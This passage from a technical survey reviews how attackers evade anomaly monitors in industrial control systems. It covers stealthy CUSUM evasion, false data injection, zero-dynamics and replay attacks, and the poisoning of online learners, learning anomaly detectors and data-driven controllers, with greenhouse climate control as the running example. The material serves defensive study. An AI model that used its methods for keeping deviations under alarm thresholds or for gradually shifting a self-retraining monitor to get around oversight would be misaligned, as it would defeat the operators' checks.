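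Cárdenas and colleagues chose b in this way for a simulated chemical reactor. They ran 10,000 simulations of 40 hours each without attacks, averaged the residuals for each sensor and set b just above the average. They then varied the alarm level τ. As τ rose, the number of false alarms fell exponentially while the detection time grew only linearly, so a high alarm level avoided false alarms with a fairly small delay in detection. At the levels they chose, the monitor detected cruder attacks within a couple of hours and raised no false alarms.

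The table overstates the test's performance because real residuals fluctuate. This form of CUSUM ignores the sign of the residual, so positive and negative noise do not cancel. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average size of the residual is 0.40, and a constant sensor error of 0.2 raises it only to 0.43. Keeping separate sums for positive and negative residuals would help with the noise, but not with a model that is consistently a little wrong.

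### What a hidden attacker can still do

A stealthy attack keeps a particular detector's score below its alarm level. Another detector, or a person with a thermometer, may still notice it. Cárdenas and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows A, B, C, b, τ and the commands to the plant, which they admit may be unrealistic. Such an attacker can, by assumption, evade the detector, so they asked how much damage the attacker could do while hiding.

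Their test case was a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a commonly simulated chemical reactor in which pressure above 3,000 kPa is unsafe. The detector missed the hidden attacks, which each lasted 20 hours, but the pressure stayed within the safe range. Attackers who tried to do all their damage at once had little effect, because the reactor had barely begun to respond when S approached the alarm level, and from then on they could make only small changes. Attacks that began slowly had more effect. The reactor was also an unusually favorable test case, because it followed the linear model closely even when disturbed. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that many large control systems are less resilient.

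Urbina and colleagues turned this approach into a general measure. Researchers normally judge a detector by the share of attacks it detects at a given rate of false alarms. That share is always zero against someone who adapts to every alarm level, so it can't show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues plot two other quantities against each other:

- the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time
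- the average time between false alarms.

A detector is better if it allows less deviation at the same false alarm rate. This measure suits a greenhouse because the amount of money a grower loses depends on the size of the deviation, whether or not anyone classifies it as an attack.

One study compared a stateless and a stateful test on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for experiments. The water level in a tank one second from now equals the present level plus the net inflow during that second divided by the area of the base. This model is accurate, so the results depended mostly on the choice of test. In 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the stateless test allowed enough deviation to spill a large amount of water, unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test could prevent a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170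 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues consider one false alarm every 170 minutes tolerable, but that is more than eight a day for one tank. A greenhouse zone with 20 to 40 sensors, each with the same rate, would have between 170 and 340 a day. The 170-minute figure is also rough, because it comes from eight hours of operation without attacks, which can have included only about three false alarms at that setting.

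The quality of the model mattered more at another stage of the plant, which controls the acidity of the water and where the chemistry is strongly nonlinear. With a linear model, a hidden attacker needed under three minutes to bring the water to an acidity that damages the filter membranes. With the best nonlinear model, the attacker needed over five. None of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely, so the extra time is useful only if somebody checks the water before it runs out.

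They also found that the controller could undo some attacks on actuators, the devices that carry out commands. In a simulated power grid, an integral controller, which reacts to the accumulated error, returned the frequency to its target after an attacker tampered with the actuators. It did not correct for false sensor readings. The controller works to bring the reported value to the target, whatever the true value is, as with the drifting greenhouse probe.

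### False readings that agree with one another

Some false readings leave the residual exactly as it was. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the software that grid operators use to work out the condition of their network. It combines m meter readings, z, to estimate n unknown quantities, x, with the model

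z = Hx + e,

where H describes the layout and electrical properties of the grid and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits all the meters, then checks whether the remaining mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. Engineers had assumed that bad readings would usually increase the mismatch. Liu and colleagues showed that they don't if the changes to the meters are the ones that a real change in the grid would have caused. The software then finds a perfectly good fit to a state that the grid is not in.

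As an analogy, three thermometers in the same air give three readings of one unknown temperature, so m = 3 and n = 1. If one thermometer reads a degree too high, its reading differs from the other two, but if all three do, the readings match as well as before and the estimate is a degree too high. A tighter threshold would not detect this, because the shared error adds no mismatch between the readings.

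Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters, which means all three in the thermometer example, can always make some undetectable change. Far fewer can be enough in a large network, because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was enough in most cases to falsify one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

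The attacker still needs the current configuration of the grid, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and access to meters that are often in protected substations. The proof uses a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators might notice something odd. A greenhouse is easier to attack in some of these respects because its layout rarely changes, and Vakhnovskyi found that most of the communication methods between field devices and the controller had no authentication.

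### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

The test that Liu and colleagues defeated looks at one moment at a time. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared such static monitors with dynamic monitors, which also use the way readings should develop over time. They defined an undetectable attack more strictly than a stealthy one. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces are identical, at every moment, to those that the plant could have produced without an attack from some starting state:

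readings(start x₁, attack) = readings(start x₂, no attack)

No analysis of the readings can separate the two cases, because the readings are the same in both. An undetectable attack exploits a gap in what the sensors measure, whereas a stealthy attack depends on the weaknesses of one detector.

A static monitor checks only whether the sensor readings agree with one another at each moment, so it can't detect an attacker who disturbs the plant itself and leaves the sensors alone. Dynamic monitors are much harder to deceive because the falsified behaviour has to obey the physics of the plant continuously. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack escapes every dynamic monitor only if it acts entirely through the plant's zero dynamics, meaning internal changes that don't affect any measurement.

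In a greenhouse with two bays and a single sensor that reports their average temperature, one bay can warm and the other cool by the same amount without changing the reading, even though the crops in both suffer. A second sensor would reveal the change, which no algorithm can detect from the average alone. Much of what happens inside a growing crop is also unmeasured, but an attacker can influence it only through heat, light, water or carbon dioxide, which usually affect the measured climate too.

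Knowing the plant's starting state can help a monitor detect attacks. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) identifies zero-dynamics attacks as undetectable without independent information about that state. With such information, the monitor can rule out some of the innocent explanations. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, show that this advantage fades when the defender knows the starting state only roughly, because the attack's trace in the residual shrinks towards zero over time. Careful measurements at planting would therefore be most useful in the first days of the crop, unless staff repeat them.

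A defender can also add something to the plant that the attacker does not know. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks and attached an artificial system with its own sensors. The system's behaviour depended on the tanks but changed at every step according to a secret key. An attacker who knew the original plant but not the key was quickly detected, but one who knew both changed the water levels substantially without being detected. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) also used auxiliary systems to detect zero-dynamics attacks. These designs need extra hardware, and Weerakkody and colleagues had not yet built theirs.

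### How many extra sensors are enough

Redundant sensors can help a monitor detect that a sensor is false and identify which one it is, but identification takes more sensors. Two thermometers in the same air can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a majority can identify a single false thermometer. Weerakkody and colleagues cite the general rule for plants without noise, which is that the defender can identify q false sensors only if it can still work out the state of the plant after removing any 2q sensors. Identifying one false thermometer therefore requires three in total, and identifying two requires five.

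The factor of two comes from ambiguity. If two of four thermometers report 20 °C and the other two report 22 °C, either pair could be false. Pasqualetti and colleagues similarly proved, for attacks on plants in general, that there is a set of k compromised components that a monitor can't identify if and only if there is a set of at most 2k that it can't detect.

The extra sensors can measure different things. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water-treatment plant so that downstream measurements could reveal an attack upstream. A grower could similarly compare a temperature probe's readings with the heat the boiler supplied. This is cheaper than installing three of every instrument, but it requires a good model of the connection.

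Urbina and colleagues looked for correlated signals in an operating US water utility. They recorded over 200 gigabytes of network traffic from a system with more than 100 controllers and found 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals. A model trained on one strongly correlated pair limited what an attacker could do undetected more than a model of a single signal did. They assumed that the attacker had compromised only one signal of the pair. The benefit would shrink or disappear if the attacker could change both.

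The main limit of redundancy is that an attacker who reaches one sensor may reach the others, as with the second greenhouse probe. In the 2q rule, q is the number of sensors the attacker controls, which a defender seldom knows. Three probes on the same unauthenticated network may offer less protection than two probes if one of the two is a plain thermometer that a worker reads and writes down.

### Physical watermarks

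An attacker can also record genuine readings and replay them later, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. The replayed values are realistic because they were once true. A physical watermark can reveal the replay. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands, for instance by running the heating slightly above or below the planned level, and their effects should appear in the next readings. A recording from last week lacks the effects of today's changes.

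Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, proved a strong guarantee for this method. At each step, the defender checks the residual in two ways: with the secret changes included in the prediction, and with them left out. If the sensor is honest, the spread of the residuals should equal the plant's normal noise in the first case, and the noise plus the effect of the secret changes in the second. Let v(t) be the distortion that a false sensor adds to the noise. If the reported readings pass both tests for ever, then

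(1/T) × [v(1)² + v(2)² + … + v(T)²] → 0 as T grows.

The average power of the distortion must be zero. In this setting, that holds even if all the sensors coordinate to report false readings, because none of them can separate the secret changes from the noise.

The guarantee requires uncompromised actuators, a secure communication network, and a correct linear model of the plant. The proof also assumes an infinitely long test. In a finite test, the defender has to accept a delay in detection and some false alarms.

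Watermarks also make control worse, because the random changes push the plant away from its best setting. In Weerakkody and colleagues' simulation of four water tanks, a watermark that made replayed readings stand out raised the control penalty, which combines deviations from the target with pump effort, by 30%. A stronger watermark improved detection but raised the penalty further. The random numbers must be hard to predict, since an insider who could work out the sequence could forge matching readings.

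Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that secret test signals, or watermarks, add nothing in the worst case, because an attack that is undetectable without the signal stays undetectable with it. This is compatible with the work above because the two results rest on different assumptions. In the worst case, the attacker can disturb the plant and adjust the readings to cancel the visible effect, while the secret signal passes through unaltered. Satchidanandan and Kumar rule out part of this attack by assuming honest actuators. Watermarks work against replay attacks, which are weaker than the worst case. Weerakkody and colleagues likewise conclude that watermarks fail against attackers who know the model well enough to make changes that do not depend on the defender's commands.

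In a greenhouse, a watermark made of secret changes to the heating could help verify that a temperature reading is live. It would be much less effective at detecting a small, slowly growing error in a live reading, because the reading would still show the effects of those changes. Only the part of the test that measures the remaining noise could reveal the error, and that part is less sensitive for slow processes.

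### Why small errors matter more in slow processes

Satchidanandan and Kumar need one more assumption to limit the error in the readings themselves: the plant has to be stable, meaning that it gradually forgets disturbances. For a plant with one state, they show that the error d in the reported value follows

d(k+1) = a × d(k) + v(k+1),

where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. If a is 0.5, half of the deviation disappears at each step. If a is 1, nothing disappears and the process simply adds up whatever enters it, as the water tank does. Engineers call such a process an integrator.

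The same equation describes how a small constant disturbance builds up in any plant with one state. The table shows the total deviation when a disturbance adds 0.1 at every step.

| Fraction that remains after each step (a) | Deviation after 100 steps | Eventual deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

An allowance of 0.1 per step is harmless in the plant where the effects of past errors fade quickly, but serious in the other plant. Even the watermark guarantee does not limit the total distortion in the integrator, because the distortions' average power can shrink to zero while their sum keeps growing.

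A constant sensor error is also harder to detect in a slow process. Many monitors predict the next reading from the last reported one. If a probe already has a constant error c, the error affects both the prediction and the new reading and mostly cancels, leaving a residual of only (1 − a) × c. Here a is the weight the model gives the last reading, which is close to 1 for a slow process. With a = 0.99, an error of 1 °C leaves a residual of 0.01 °C, which noise would easily hide. The monitor can avoid this by predicting from a trusted starting point without using the suspect probe, but small errors in the model then accumulate.

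Even a monitor that measures the whole temperature error may allow a large total effect, because crops respond to accumulated warmth. In the CUSUM test with b = 0.5 °C, sampled every five minutes and without noise, an error of 0.7 °C triggers the alarm after about two hours, when the crop has lost or gained only about 0.06 degree-days. An error of 0.5 °C never triggers it and adds up to 20 degree-days over a 40-day crop, more than 300 times as much. Growers should therefore choose b according to the total error the crop can tolerate over a whole cycle, although noise may rule out a value that small.

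Slow processes can give operators time to respond. In the simulated reactor, an undisguised false pressure reading took about 20 hours to bring the plant to an unsafe state, and Cárdenas and colleagues point out that operators could use such a delay to notice and intervene. The same is true of a greenhouse that is a degree too cold, as long as something prompts a person to check. If the error is hidden, the delay doesn't help, because nobody has a reason to check.

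### When the model learns too

All these results depend on a model that stays correct, and none of the studies considers an attacker whose readings change the model's equations. Weerakkody and colleagues state that the defender knows A, B, C, the noise levels and the initial estimate of the state, and Satchidanandan and Kumar calculate their tests from known plant equations. The attack described by Liu and colleagues succeeds even though the grid software has a correct H.

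A fixed reference model comes closest to meeting this assumption, but it becomes outdated as the canopy grows. Residuals then increase even without an attack, and the defender has to either raise b to avoid constant alarms or refit A, B and C, which carries the risk shown in the drifting probe example.

The alarm settings have the same problem. Cárdenas and colleagues calculated b from simulations they knew were free of attacks, and Urbina and colleagues measured false alarms during eight hours without attacks on their test plant. A grower who recalibrates b every week can't be sure that the week's data are free of attacks. If a false probe raises the average residual from 0.4 to 0.6, a routine that sets b slightly above the recent average will raise b past 0.6 and treat the error as normal.

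Automatic recovery is also less safe when the model has learned from the sensor it is checking. Cárdenas and colleagues replaced a suspect reading with the model's estimate whenever their detector raised an alarm. This worked well against detectable attacks and did little harm after false alarms. In 1,000 simulations with deliberately sensitive settings, the pressure stayed below 2,800 kPa. They recommended the replacement as a temporary measure until a person could investigate. If the model had learned from the suspect sensor for the past month, however, its estimate could contain the same error, in which case the controller would still be acting on a false value.

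The residual is much weaker evidence when the prediction may be false. Results in learning theory also show that there are limits to what any test can find in poisoned data alone.

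## What theory proves about learners trained on poisoned data

A simple online learner adjusts its model slightly after each new example. Many such learners use gradient descent, which follows the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t)).

Here θ is the list of numbers that make up the model, x(t) is the latest input, and y(t) is the outcome recorded for it in the data. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicted y(t). Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the learner moves θ a small step the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

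Suppose θ is a single number, the warming in °C that one unit of heating causes, and its true value is 0.5. The software tests one unit of heating at a time, and its loss is half the squared error. With η = 0.1, each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the reported warming y(t), whether or not the report is true. If a false probe starts to report 0.6 °C, θ covers half the distance to 0.6 in about seven updates and 90% in 22.

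In all the results on online learners below, the attacker poisons the data while the model is learning, and none of these results involves a physical plant.

### When a filter on incoming data can stop poisoning

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attacker by their aims. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, such as a classifier that a company trains on a stream of data and then ships. A fully-online attacker wants the model to be wrong throughout. The fully-online attacker is a greater threat to a greenhouse that uses its model every day.

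Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied whether filtering incoming examples could stop poisoning attacks. Their learner used logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, and the filter discarded every example that failed a fixed test. The attacker knew the learner and the filter, and could add false examples but not alter honest ones. In the main analysis, which concerned the final model, the attacker also knew all the honest data in advance and could add examples anywhere in the stream.

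Each example that passes the filter pushes the model in a direction that depends on the example, so the filter limits the directions in which the model can move. Wang and colleagues found that this leads to three regimes:

- Poisoning is fast if the filter admits examples that push straight towards the attacker's target, including very small ones. The number of false examples then grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. In the heating example, similarly, about seven more updates halve whatever gap remains.
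- Poisoning is impossible if no combination of admissible pushes points towards the target. A walker whose every step goes at least slightly north can't end up south of the start, however many steps the walk has.
- In between, the filter admits some examples that push towards the target but excludes the very small ones. The outcome then ranges from impossible to fast, depending on the details.

Poisoning is always fast against a filter that rejects only unusually large inputs. Tightening the filter increases the number of false examples the attacker needs, but it also discards honest ones. Two other filters measure how far each example is from the average of its class. One uses the ordinary distance, and the other, called Slab, uses only the distance along the line that joins the two class averages. Either filter can leave poisoning fast or make it impossible, depending on the threshold.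 In tests on breast-cancer records, film reviews and two sets of images, Slab could make the attacker's target unreachable while admitting 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

Both of these filters calculate the class averages from an initial dataset that the attacker can't corrupt. The attacker may know exactly where the filters' boundaries are, but the impossibility result depends on the attacker being unable to move them. In a greenhouse, the clean averages would go out of date, like the fixed reference model in the drifting-probe example. If the grower recalculated them from recent readings, the theorem would no longer apply.

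The damage an attacker can do also depends on how fast the model learns from honest data. Wang and colleagues compared two tasks in which a fully-online attacker adds one false example for every ten honest ones, and the learner's only defense is the weak filter on size. In the easy task, each honest example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. The hard task has 10,000 separate features, and each honest example gives information about only one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples in this task.

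In the experiments, as the theory predicted, the learner made the fewest errors on the nine-feature cancer data and the most on the film reviews. The best thresholds mostly kept 70% or 90% of the examples, because stricter filters slowed learning too much.

A greenhouse climate model can have few parameters, but that is not necessarily reassuring. In these examples there is ten times as much clean data as false data, whereas a compromised probe can falsify every reading it sends.

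### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, described the attacker as a controller and the learner as the plant. The learner's current model is part of the state, the update rule determines how the state changes, and the falsified data are the commands. The attacker tries to keep the following cost low at every step:

cost = λ × (failure to corrupt the model) + (size of the change to the data)

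The weight λ sets how much the attacker values corrupting the model relative to keeping changes small. Each further step into the future multiplies a cost by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

This attacker knows the update rule, the initial model and the data so far, but neither the future data nor the distribution they come from. The attacker therefore has to estimate the distribution from past observations. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the attack becomes as a result:

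extra cost ≤ γGε / (1 − γ)²

Here G is the largest possible cost of one step, and ε is the error in the estimated distribution, on a scale from 0 to 2. If the data can take only finitely many values, the limit shrinks as 1/√n after n observations, so four times as many observations halve it. If the process stays the same, keeping future data secret therefore offers only temporary protection.

However, the limit is weak for patient attackers. The total cost can never exceed G / (1 − γ) anyway, so with γ = 0.99 the formula gives a useful limit only if ε is below about 0.01. An attacker who wanted to spoil a harvest weeks away would have a γ close to 1 if each step lasted a few minutes. The proof also assumes that every data point is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but greenhouse readings depend on previous readings and on the season.

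### A sudden collapse after a gradual change

A poisoned model can drift a long way before its accuracy drops. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) studied attackers who alter the reported outcomes in a data stream but not the inputs. These attackers balance the damage to the model against a penalty for changing the data. The attack strength s is high when this penalty is low.

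For a linear model that learns from very large batches, Margiotta and colleagues proved that the model eventually settles at a fixed fraction d of the distance from the true model to the attacker's target:

d = s / (1 + s)

This fraction rises smoothly with s. Accuracy behaves differently if the model sorts examples into two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed.

| Attack strength s | Distance moved towards the target | Accuracy |
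|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% |

Up to the halfway point, the model's scores shrink but keep the right sign, so every answer is still correct. Beyond it, all the signs are reversed. The critical strength is therefore s = 1. A grower who checked only how often the software's yes-or-no decisions were right could miss most of the drift. Numerical forecasts would get worse gradually, which would be easier to notice if the grower had true values for comparison.

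Batch size also matters when the attacker plans only one step ahead and changes all the outcomes in a batch by the same rule. An attack on a learner that updates after every example is then about as effective as an attack three times as strong on a learner that uses very large batches. If the attacker can alter only half of each large batch, the attack's effective strength is halved. Weekly refitting on thousands of readings therefore seems safer than constant updating, but only if the attacker cannot tailor the change to each reading.

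In experiments with handwritten digits and with photographs of cats and dogs, four types of model showed a similar collapse in accuracy. The proof assumes that the attacker knows how the data are generated and how the model learns, and that the learner has no defence. It also assumes that successive examples are independent, but successive readings from one greenhouse are usually very similar. Margiotta and colleagues leave data correlated over time as an open problem.

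### How far an attacker can shift a learning detector

Anomaly detectors that learn from recent data face a similar threat. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that keeps the average c of its training data and raises an alarm if a new point is further than a radius r from c. The detector updates c with the points it accepts. An attacker who adds false points inside the radius can thus gradually shift c until the detector accepts something it would once have flagged.

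The attacker in this analysis knows the method and all the training data, but can only add new points. Kloft and Laskov measured the shift D in units of the radius. If the detector starts with n points, never forgets any, and receives i false points, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If it instead keeps a fixed number n of points and replaces old ones, the worst case is

D = i/n.

The table shows how many false points the attacker needs if n = 100.

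| Shift of the average | Detector that never forgets | Detector with a fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 172 | 100 |
| 2 radii | at least 639 | 200 |
| 5 radii | at least 14,741 | 500 |

A detector that never discards old training data is harder to shift because each new point has less influence than the one before. For the same reason, it adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining it.

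The table assumes that every new point comes from the attacker. If only a share ν does and the rest are honest, the honest points keep pulling the average back. The expected shift then never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν),

no matter how long the attack lasts. This is about 0.05 radii for a share of 5%, one radius for 50% and nine radii for 90%. At 100% there is no limit.

As the average moves, the detector may begin to reject honest points, which weakens their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap α, the defender restores a safe version of the detector and temporarily stops the learning. The limit becomes

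(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is about 0.06 radii, hardly more than before.

They tested the attacks using 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 types of attack, with no limit on the attacker's share. The attacker succeeded after replacing a number of points equal to at most 35% of the training set's original size. The reassuring results therefore depend mostly on limiting the attacker's share.

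These results are relevant to greenhouses because the detector learns from readings alone, without waiting for a harvest. But the limit of ν / (1 − ν) assumes that the average of the honest data stays the same, whereas the average humidity in a greenhouse changes as the crop grows. The limit also depends on what counts as the attacker's share. Someone who controls one probe out of twenty supplies 5% of all readings but 100% of the readings from that probe. If the detector keeps a separate average for each probe, a limit calculated from the 5% share gives no protection.

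### Why no test can certify a record as clean

Data-driven control means designing a controller from recorded data instead of from a known model of the process. A company might vary the heating in a greenhouse for a few days, record the temperatures, and calculate the controller from the log. Three papers from 2026 examine what can happen if someone falsifies such a log. All three assume that the process is linear and that the attacker poisons the data before the controller starts to run.

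*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) uses the same plant equations as the studies of monitors with a trusted model, without noise. But the designer doesn't know the matrices A, B and C, which describe how the plant behaves and what its sensors measure. The attacker knows everything about the plant. The records of the commands and of some sensors are protected, but the attacker can change the stored readings of the other sensors in any way. The paper assumes that live readings during operation are untampered.

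A central proposition, from June 2026, is that no test on a dataset alone can certify that it is free of poisoning, because an altered record of one plant can be identical to an honest record of another. The simplest illustration is a probe whose scale the designer doesn't know. In the table, two hypothetical greenhouses cool the same way with the heating off.

| | Greenhouse A | Greenhouse B |
|---|---|---|
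| True temperature above outdoors | 10, 9, 8.1 °C | 10, 9, 8.1 °C |
| Scale of the probe | 1 unit per °C | 2 units per °C |
| Honest readings | 10, 9, 8.1 | 20, 18, 16.2 |
| Change by the attacker | none | halves every reading |
| Stored record | 10, 9, 8.1 | 10, 9, 8.1 |

A test that uses only the stored record must give the same answer for both greenhouses, because their records match exactly. It therefore either misses the poisoning in B or raises a false alarm about A, and a longer record or better statistics would not help. The live probe in B still reports two units per degree, so a controller designed from the halved record would misjudge how strongly heating affects the live readings.

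By contrast, redundant sensors help a monitor that has a fixed and correct model. A defender with three thermometers can tell which one is false because the defender knows that all three measure the same air. In the equations, this knowledge is the matrix C. Without it, readings of 20, 20 and 22 could mean that the third thermometer is false or that it hangs in a warmer spot. Shinohara and colleagues note that even knowing the maximum number of falsified sensors doesn't remove the problem.

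Growers usually know more than the designer in this proposition does. A probe that reports in degrees Celsius has a known scale, and somebody knows where it hangs. The scale example would not apply to such a probe if someone had recently calibrated it. The proposition is more worrying for signals without a fixed scale, such as a camera's index of leaf cover, if the software has to learn from the same data what the index means.

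The same ambiguity means that unprotected data can't improve a worst-case guarantee. Whatever the unprotected readings are, any plant that fits the protected data could be the real one, because an attacker could have altered the readings. A designer who wants such a guarantee therefore does best to ignore unprotected data. This is cautious, but it wastes useful information in the more likely case that nobody has touched the data.

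The other result is that if the humidity sensor's records are unprotected, no design based on the dataset alone can guarantee that humidity will stay below a given maximum. Humidity in the real greenhouse may well stay below it, but the same data could have come from a greenhouse where it wouldn't. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that designers should protect the records of every quantity that has a hard limit.

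A simulation of a rod balanced on a moving cart illustrates this. The attacker had altered the stored speed readings, and an ordinary data-driven controller lost control in all 20 trials. A controller designed from the two protected sensors, which measured position and angle, followed its targets well but broke the speed limit because it did not account for speed.

The impossibility applies only when the designer has nothing but the dataset. Detection can become possible if the designer knows that a long enough stretch of the data is clean, or has trustworthy measurements from outside the dataset. The same paper's repair method, Secure DeePC, relies on uncorrupted live readings.

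### Unchanged anomaly scores

*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) assumes a designer who knows more about the plant, namely a set of plausible values for A and how the plant's random noise behaves. To check a record, the designer adds up the squared residuals under each plausible model, after adjusting for the noise, and takes the smallest total as the anomaly score. A high score means that no plausible model explains the data well.

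The attacker intercepts sensor readings while the designer is collecting data, and stops before the controller goes into use. The attacker knows the true plant, the design method and the anomaly score, but can't see future readings. The paper, from October 2026, therefore studies which manipulations leave the score exactly the same for any future readings.

Tsuboi and colleagues considered all manipulations that rescale, mix or shift the readings from one moment, and proved which of them give the poisoned record the same score as the honest one. Such a manipulation must stay the same throughout data collection, add no fixed offset, preserve the statistical pattern of the noise, and turn every plausible plant into another plausible plant. These manipulations can't be detected from the score at any alarm level.

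The theorem also has limits that help defenders. A fixed error in a probe is an offset, and an error that grows every week changes over time, so neither leaves the score unchanged on all possible data. The change may still be too small to cause an alarm. The proof assumes that the designer knows nothing in advance about how commands affect the plant. A grower knows that heating warms the air, and that knowledge would probably rule out some of the manipulations.

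The theorem doesn't prove that the resulting controller will fail. Tsuboi and colleagues showed this only in simulation, using a model of a suspension system and 15 noise-free time steps. With unpoisoned data, the slowest-shrinking deviation from the target fell to about 0.92 times its size at each step. With poisoned data, deviations eventually grew by a factor of about 2.7 per step, while the anomaly score stayed practically at zero. An older attack method that changed the data by a similar amount produced growth by a factor of only 1.23 per step and an anomaly score above 22,000.

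The harm required large changes to the data. When the researchers penalised large changes, the manipulation shrank to about two fifths of its earlier size and the plant remained stable. Someone who plotted the more heavily altered readings might notice that they looked wrong, although the designer would have no unaltered copy for comparison.

### Controllers that destabilise the real plant

In April 2026, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that such harm can be unavoidable. Their attacker doesn't know the plant's equations or how the designer will calculate the controller, but has the complete record of a test run, including the commands, and can rewrite the recorded states before the designer uses them. The attacker also assumes that the designer wants a stable system.

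They proved that the attacker can alter the record so that every linear feedback controller that would stabilise the plant the altered record describes makes the real plant unstable. The altered record is a valid history of a different plant, and no linear feedback controller can stabilise both plants, so a better design method doesn't help. For the kind of alteration they studied, they also proved that the attack works only if the two plants differ by at least a certain amount. Below that amount, at least one controller would stabilise both.

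That size may give the attack away. In a simulated chemical reactor, the altered record moved far from the true one within a few steps, and the gap grew exponentially. Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the altered record still obeys the equations of a possible system. That is true for a test that checks only whether the record fits such equations, but a grower would surely question a record in which a greenhouse's temperature kept rising exponentially.

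The proof also requires sensors that measure the controlled system's entire state, without noise. The only tests with noisy data were simulations, in which the attack still worked under moderate noise. Greenhouse crops have many states that nobody measures, so the theorem applies more directly to air temperature or a water tank than to a whole greenhouse.

Instability is also less worrying in a slow process than small, steady errors in temperature, which the destabilisation theorem doesn't cover. An unstable climate controller would cause growing swings or drive the heating to its limits, and staff would have a good chance of noticing this well before harvest.

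### Which results apply when outcomes arrive late

None of these papers models a true outcome that arrives weeks after the decisions that caused it. Some of their results still apply to slow processes because their proofs don't depend on timing.

The impossibility proposition concerns the content of a record, so it holds whether the readings are a second or a day apart, as long as the controlled system is linear and the other assumptions hold. An uncorrupted harvest weight would be additional evidence, but it comes too late to help the current crop. The theorems on anomaly scores and destabilised controllers also hold for time steps of any length. They assume that the record is complete before anyone designs a controller, so they don't cover cases where some outcomes are still missing at that point.

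Kloft and Laskov's limits do not require outcome data, so they can apply no matter how late the harvest is, provided that the average of the honest data does not change and enough of the data is honest.

The results on filters, optimal control and critical attack strength are only suggestive for slow processes, because they assume the learner can use each example as soon as it arrives, including the honest examples that undo the damage. The simulated lettuce greenhouse described earlier made 3,840 decisions for a single harvest weight. If false sensor readings entered its model throughout the crop and an honest outcome arrived only at the end, the attacker would probably have a larger advantage than these theorems imply, but the formulas don't show how much larger.

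*Continual learning*, in which a model learns one task after another, looks like a closer match, since each crop could count as a task. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how many tasks they poison, how much they may change the data each time, and whether the changes shift the average or only add scatter. A probe that reads too high shifts the average. The paper's attacker knows the current model and the dataset, and poisons the data during training.

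A greenhouse that retrains every week also combines two situations that these papers treat separately. The control papers assume that a controller is trained on one poisoned record and doesn't learn from further poisoned data. The online learning papers assume a continuing stream of data, some of it poisoned, but the model's decisions don't affect the honest data that come next. In the greenhouse, this week's falsified readings affect the next controller, which changes the real climate and therefore the readings used for the following refit. These theorems don't cover that feedback loop, so most of what is known about it has to come from experiments.

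## Experiments on monitors that retrain on their own data

One of the older experiments on a monitor that retrains itself involved internet traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used measurements from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 hubs. The data gave the average traffic on each of 54 links over every five-minute interval, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

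The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds patterns in the way many quantities vary together. Four patterns described normal traffic well. The monitor raised an alarm when the residual, the part of the traffic that these patterns could not explain, was large. It learned the patterns from one week of traffic and used them to check the next week's.

The simulated attacker wanted to flood one route with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without triggering the alarm. The attacker controlled a single hub and first sent junk traffic along that route so that the monitor would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

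| Extra traffic during training | Share of floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | about 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Growing by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |

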